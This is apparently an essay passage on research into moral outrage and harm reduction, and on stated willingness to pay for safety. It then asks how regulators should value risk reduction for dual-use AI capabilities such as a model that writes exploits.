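Support for harm reduction was lowest for the most stigmatized activity, but many people wanted both approaches. At least 35% of those who considered heroin must have favoured both, since support for the two approaches was 85% and 50%, which adds up to 135%. Across all four activities, support for one approach was almost unrelated to support for the other. The comparison is also imperfect because the policies differ, and someone might dislike handing out needles for reasons that don't apply to building a park.

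The second study asked 993 Californians about six issues, including heroin, fast food and air pollution, and whether words such as "immoral", "fun" and "harmless" described the behaviour. People who considered it immoral, disgusting, irresponsible or dangerous were more likely to favour stopping it over making it safer, and disgust was the best single predictor. Calling it harmless, common or nobody else's business made no clear difference once the researcher controlled for the other answers.

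MacCoun concludes that opposition to harm reduction comes more from moral outrage than from views about managing risk. But "dangerous" was one of the four words in the measure of outrage. In the first study, people who thought heroin, teenage sex or skateboarding did more harm to those involved were also more inclined to favour stopping the activity. Concern about risk may explain some of what MacCoun attributes to outrage. The second survey reached only a quarter of eligible households.

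The way a policy reduces harm can matter too. Californians liked the idea of teaching businesses to make their pollution less hazardous, but disliked letting companies trade permits to pollute. MacCoun quotes the philosopher Michael Sandel's objection that a fine marks pollution as wrong, whereas a fee makes it an ordinary business cost. A licence to sell exploits to spyware companies might meet the same objection, even if its conditions made the trade safer.

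In the third study, MacCoun looked for a case in which liberals would oppose harm reduction. Half of 58 mostly liberal public policy students at Berkeley considered heroin. The other half considered female genital cutting and an Italian doctor's proposal to replace it with a symbolic procedure that draws a drop or two of blood. The first group preferred needle exchange to efforts to stop heroin use, but the second preferred efforts to stop genital cutting to offering the safer procedure.

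MacCoun says outrage accounted for the lower support for harm reduction with genital cutting. The published figures suggest it explained less than half of the difference, since the statistical effect of the topic fell from −0.62 to −0.36 when the analysis included outrage. Consent could explain some of the rest, because most people who try heroin choose to, whereas parents impose cutting on young girls. It is reasonable to insist more firmly on ending something that adults do to a child.

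Better evidence could change the minds of some opponents of harm reduction. MacCoun defines total harm as the average harm of each act multiplied by the number of people who do it and how often they do it. If clean needles halved the harm of each injection but increased the number of users by 20%, total harm would still fall by 40%. MacCoun suggests asking opponents whether they would still object if needle exchange reduced total harm, and if it did so without increasing drug use. Those who say yes to both could then be asked whether they would oppose drug use even if it were completely harmless. No safety measure can answer the objection of someone who still says yes.

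In Scientific American's *Changing Perceptions about Harm Can Temper Moral Outrage*, the psychologists Jordan Wylie and Ana Gantman describe their four studies of more than 1,000 Americans, which covered smoking, gun ownership and risky sex. In general, people who thought a behaviour was more wrong gave less support to policies that would make it safer. But people who thought gun ownership or risky sex was more *harmful* gave those policies more support.

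In the last study, Wylie and Gantman asked whether each behaviour would still be wrong if it did no harm. The more strongly people felt that it would, the less they supported harm reduction. Others objected only because of the harm, and they could support a policy that reduced it. Wylie and Gantman conclude that making an activity safer can make it more acceptable to some people. This is plausible, but their article doesn't describe a direct test, in which people judge an activity again after learning that it has become safer. People may find it easier to accept a harmless version in a hypothetical question than to believe that a real safety measure works.

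An AI company that wants support for safer access to an exploit-writing model could show that its safeguards work. This could persuade someone who fears attacks on hospitals, but it would do little to persuade someone who thinks selling exploits is wrong in itself.

### Evidence about AI

To isolate the effect of purpose on spending, an experiment would have to change only the purpose, keep the risk the same and ask how much people would pay for safety. There seems to be no published experiment on AI that does this. *The value of safety or the value of the good?* (Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of Swedes about eight ways of protecting vulnerable road users, designed to see whether the value people put on a lower risk depends on what provides it. Researchers could adapt this method to vary the reason for a journey, or the reason for using an AI model.

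Surveys about AI mostly measure support for a use or a policy rather than what people would spend on safety. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Support was higher for non-lethal uses, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. The uses differ in potential harm as well as purpose, so the survey doesn't isolate the effect of purpose.

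Jungherr and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use. They suggest that some people may think the risks make military AI a strategic necessity. If so, a person can fear a capability and still want their own side to have it, and a measure of fear alone would not predict whether they want a ban.

Americans seem to prefer making advanced AI safer when they consider it in general. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, who chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative offered. The institute campaigns on AI policy, and the wording of the alternatives may have helped its preferred option. Voters also don't have to pay anything to choose a standard in a poll.

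Other researchers have studied trade-offs by asking people to compare policies whose features vary. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) used this method in seven countries to study priorities such as innovation and safety. Ehret's *Public preferences for governing AI technology* investigated how moral and economic concerns affect whether people want to restrict or prohibit AI. This is closer to the choice between making an activity safer and stopping it, but support for a restriction doesn't measure how much money people would spend on safety.

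*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a hypothetical planner acting in society's best interest would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to eliminate a 10% risk that AI causes immediate human extinction. This figure comes from the model's assumptions, not from a survey of what people would be willing to give up.

The experiment suggested earlier, about a hospital tester's server and an extortionist's, could provide better evidence with a few more questions. Participants could read that a thief has a 4% chance of stealing the exploits within a year, and that better security would cut this to 2%. They would choose between leaving the server alone, securing it and shutting the operation down, and then say how much they would pay for the security and how much for the shutdown. Researchers could then tell whether people who offered little for security accepted the risk or wanted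 the operation shut down instead.

### What a stated price measures

Even a good experiment would produce answers that are hard to interpret, because people often treat a question about willingness to pay as a question about how much they care. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) describes a survey about migrating birds that drown in uncovered oil ponds. On average, people said they would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds a year, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Kahneman and his colleagues argue that people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil, and that their feelings about that image determine the amount.

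In a British survey that Kahneman and colleagues cite, people said they would pay only 29% more for a road-safety programme that prevented three times as many injuries. A regulator who took both answers literally would conclude that preventing an injury through the larger programme is worth less than half as much as preventing one through the smaller.

For *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (1994), Kahneman and Ritov gave 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum short descriptions of public problems. Some visitors said how much they would contribute to a proposed solution, while others rated how important the problem was without reading about any solution. The two groups' answers ranked the problems in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.76. Kahneman and Ritov think people respond as they would to a charity appeal, where the urgency of the problem matters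 more than the details of the solution.

If people offered more to secure the extortionist's server, the extra money might therefore express their dislike of extortion and depend very little on how much the security would reduce the risk. Kahneman and colleagues describe a related experiment in which 899 adults eligible for jury service judged companies that had injured people. The cases that outraged people most also tended to receive the largest punitive damages. People were equally outraged whether the injury was severe or mild, but the severity did affect how much they awarded, so outrage was not the only influence.

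The oil company Chevron helped fund Kahneman and colleagues' 1993 study. It had a stake in this criticism because lawsuits over environmental damage relied on surveys of this kind at the time. But other researchers have found the same insensitivity to quantity, including in the survey about birds.

A description of a purpose could also change people's answers by suggesting what safety will cost. Baron and Maxwell (1996), in *Cost of public goods affects willingness to pay for them*, asked 41 people what they would pay to remove a cancer-causing chemical from a community. In a town of 10,000 people with 200 expected cancers, the typical answer was $2,188 if the cleanup would cost $1 million and $5,054 if it would cost $10 million, even though the benefit was the same. Across all the cases, multiplying the cost by ten changed the answers more than multiplying the number of cancers by ten. Readers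 might similarly assume that a professional testing company needs more expensive security than a criminal gang, and offer more for that reason alone.

The form of payment also matters. *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, a study of environmental spending, found that a model of moral obligation explained what people said they would pay, except when the payment was a tax. People also say they would pay more when the money is hypothetical. Bulte and colleagues obtained lower figures when they used standard techniques for making people take a hypothetical question more seriously.

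Small probabilities also make it hard to measure what people would pay for safety. In *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff doubts that most people could say reliably what they would pay to avoid a one in 100,000 chance of death. Economists can instead study real choices, such as the extra wages people accept for dangerous work, but workers may not know the risks and may choose a job for other reasons. Wolff cites wage studies whose estimates of the value of preventing one death range from $0.7 million to $16.3 million in 1997 dollars. A modest effect of purpose would be hard to detect in estimates that vary this much.

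### Whether to value every risk reduction equally

Regulators still have to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. Many use a value of preventing a fatality, which Wolff says was a little over £1 million in Britain in the mid-2000s. If the average person would pay £10 to reduce their risk of death by one in 100,000, then 100,000 people would together pay £1 million to prevent one expected death. By that standard, a measure that costs £1 million and prevents two expected deaths is worth its cost, because it costs £500,000 per death prevented. The figure is a value for many small reductions in risk, not for any particular person's life.

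The main argument for using the same figure for each death prevented, whatever an activity's purpose, is that it saves more lives. Suppose a regulator spends £5 million protecting patients from accidents during security tests, at £1 million for each death prevented. Because extortion outrages the public, it spends another £5 million protecting them from extortionists, at £5 million for each death prevented. Together, this spending prevents six deaths. If the regulator could spend the whole £10 million at the lower cost, it would prevent ten, saving four more patients.

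Anger at criminals is a better reason for punishing them than for paying more to prevent the same injury, even if the public is entitled to spend its money on what it cares about. *Willingness to pay for other species' well-being* similarly argues that when economists value reducing harm to wildlife, they should subtract any outrage about the cause.

Wolff argues that there can be good reasons to spend more on some people's safety than on others'. About two-thirds of the deaths on Britain's railways were suicides, and most of the rest were trespassers. Passengers killed in train accidents were probably less than 3% of the total. Wolff suspects that the railways nonetheless spent more to prevent a passenger's death than an adult trespasser's. He thinks this can be justified because a railway has a special responsibility for its passengers and staff, while an adult who walks onto the track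 shares the responsibility for what happens. Child trespassers are different because they are less able to judge the danger.

Spending less to protect trespassers doesn't mean that their lives are worth less. Parents may likewise spend more on their children's safety than on their own because they are responsible for their children. Wolff suggests replacing the value of preventing a fatality with the value of reducing a standard risk of death, such as one in a million. A regulator could then spend more to reduce some risks than others without appearing to rank people's lives.

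Consent already affects some safety rules. Wolff describes British guidance that treated a yearly risk of death as unacceptable above one in 1,000 for workers and above one in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. Workers have agreed to the job and are paid for it, so there is a case for letting them face more danger than the public.

Wolff also compares an asteroid strike with an imaginary nuclear technology that has the same chance of killing 1.5 billion people. People would probably demand more protection from the technology, because society can choose not to use it and its profits can pay for safety. These are good reasons to make an AI company pay for safeguards before asking taxpayers to, but weaker reasons to value the deaths differently, since the victims are equally badly off in both cases.

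Wolff's argument about blame also applies less well to hacking. On the railway, the person who behaves recklessly is often the one who dies. When an extortionist disables a hospital, or a thief attacks it with an exploit stolen from a legitimate tester, the patients who may die have done nothing wrong and have not agreed to the risk. Blame can help decide who should pay or go to prison, but it gives no reason to protect patients less in one case than in the other.

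Fischhoff (1994) argues in *Acceptable Risk* that nobody should judge a technology's risks apart from its benefits, or without considering the views of everyone who may be exposed. That is right when deciding whether to allow the technology at all, but it is easy to count the benefit twice when deciding whether to add a safeguard. A worthy purpose might then seem to justify a lower standard of safety.

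Suppose an activity brings £50 million in benefits and causes 20 expected deaths, which the regulator values at £1 million each. Its net value is £30 million. A safeguard that costs £6 million and prevents ten of the deaths would raise this to £34 million. If the regulator halved the value of each death because the activity is so useful, the safeguard would appear to be worth only £5 million, and the regulator would reject it. But the activity brings £50 million with or without the safeguard, so its usefulness should not affect this decision. It would matter only if the safeguard reduced it, as a filter that blocks defenders does, and the regulator should then add that loss to the safeguard's cost.

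### One capability with several purposes

Varying the value of safety by purpose is much harder when a capability has several purposes. A model that writes exploits may serve hospital security testers, academic researchers and criminals in the same hour. Better protection against theft of the model would reduce the risk to everyone a thief might attack, whatever the model's existing customers use it for.

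Suppose a regulator values preventing a death at £1 million if it results from defensive use and £3 million if it results from criminal use. A safeguard that reduces both risks costs £1.8 million for each death prevented. It is worth its cost only if criminal use accounts for at least 40% of the deaths it would prevent. The regulator would have to estimate that share, even though the company itself often cannot tell a tester from a criminal. If the regulator used the same value for both, it would need to know only how many deaths the safeguard would prevent and what it would cost.

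Requiring different amounts of safety spending for different purposes would reward companies for how they describe their products, as would a law based only on intended purpose. If purposes people condemn required more spending, every company would present its model as a tool for defenders. If worthy purposes required more, a company might prefer to call its model a general programming assistant.

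The police can close a company that supplies only extortionists, and few people would want to spend public money on making its server safer first. The criminal use of a general model is harder to ban without also affecting lawful uses, so even people who want the criminal use stopped have a reason to pay for safeguards.

A regulator can take account of consent by looking at who is exposed to the risk, without first deciding what a capability is for. A bank that hires a penetration tester accepts some chance that the test will crash its own systems, and can negotiate the price and the precautions. Its customers have less say. If a thief steals the tester's exploit and uses it to attack a hospital, the hospital has no say at all. The regulator could let the bank accept a higher risk to itself while setting a stricter limit on the risk to outsiders, and could apply the same limit to testers,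 researchers and AI companies.
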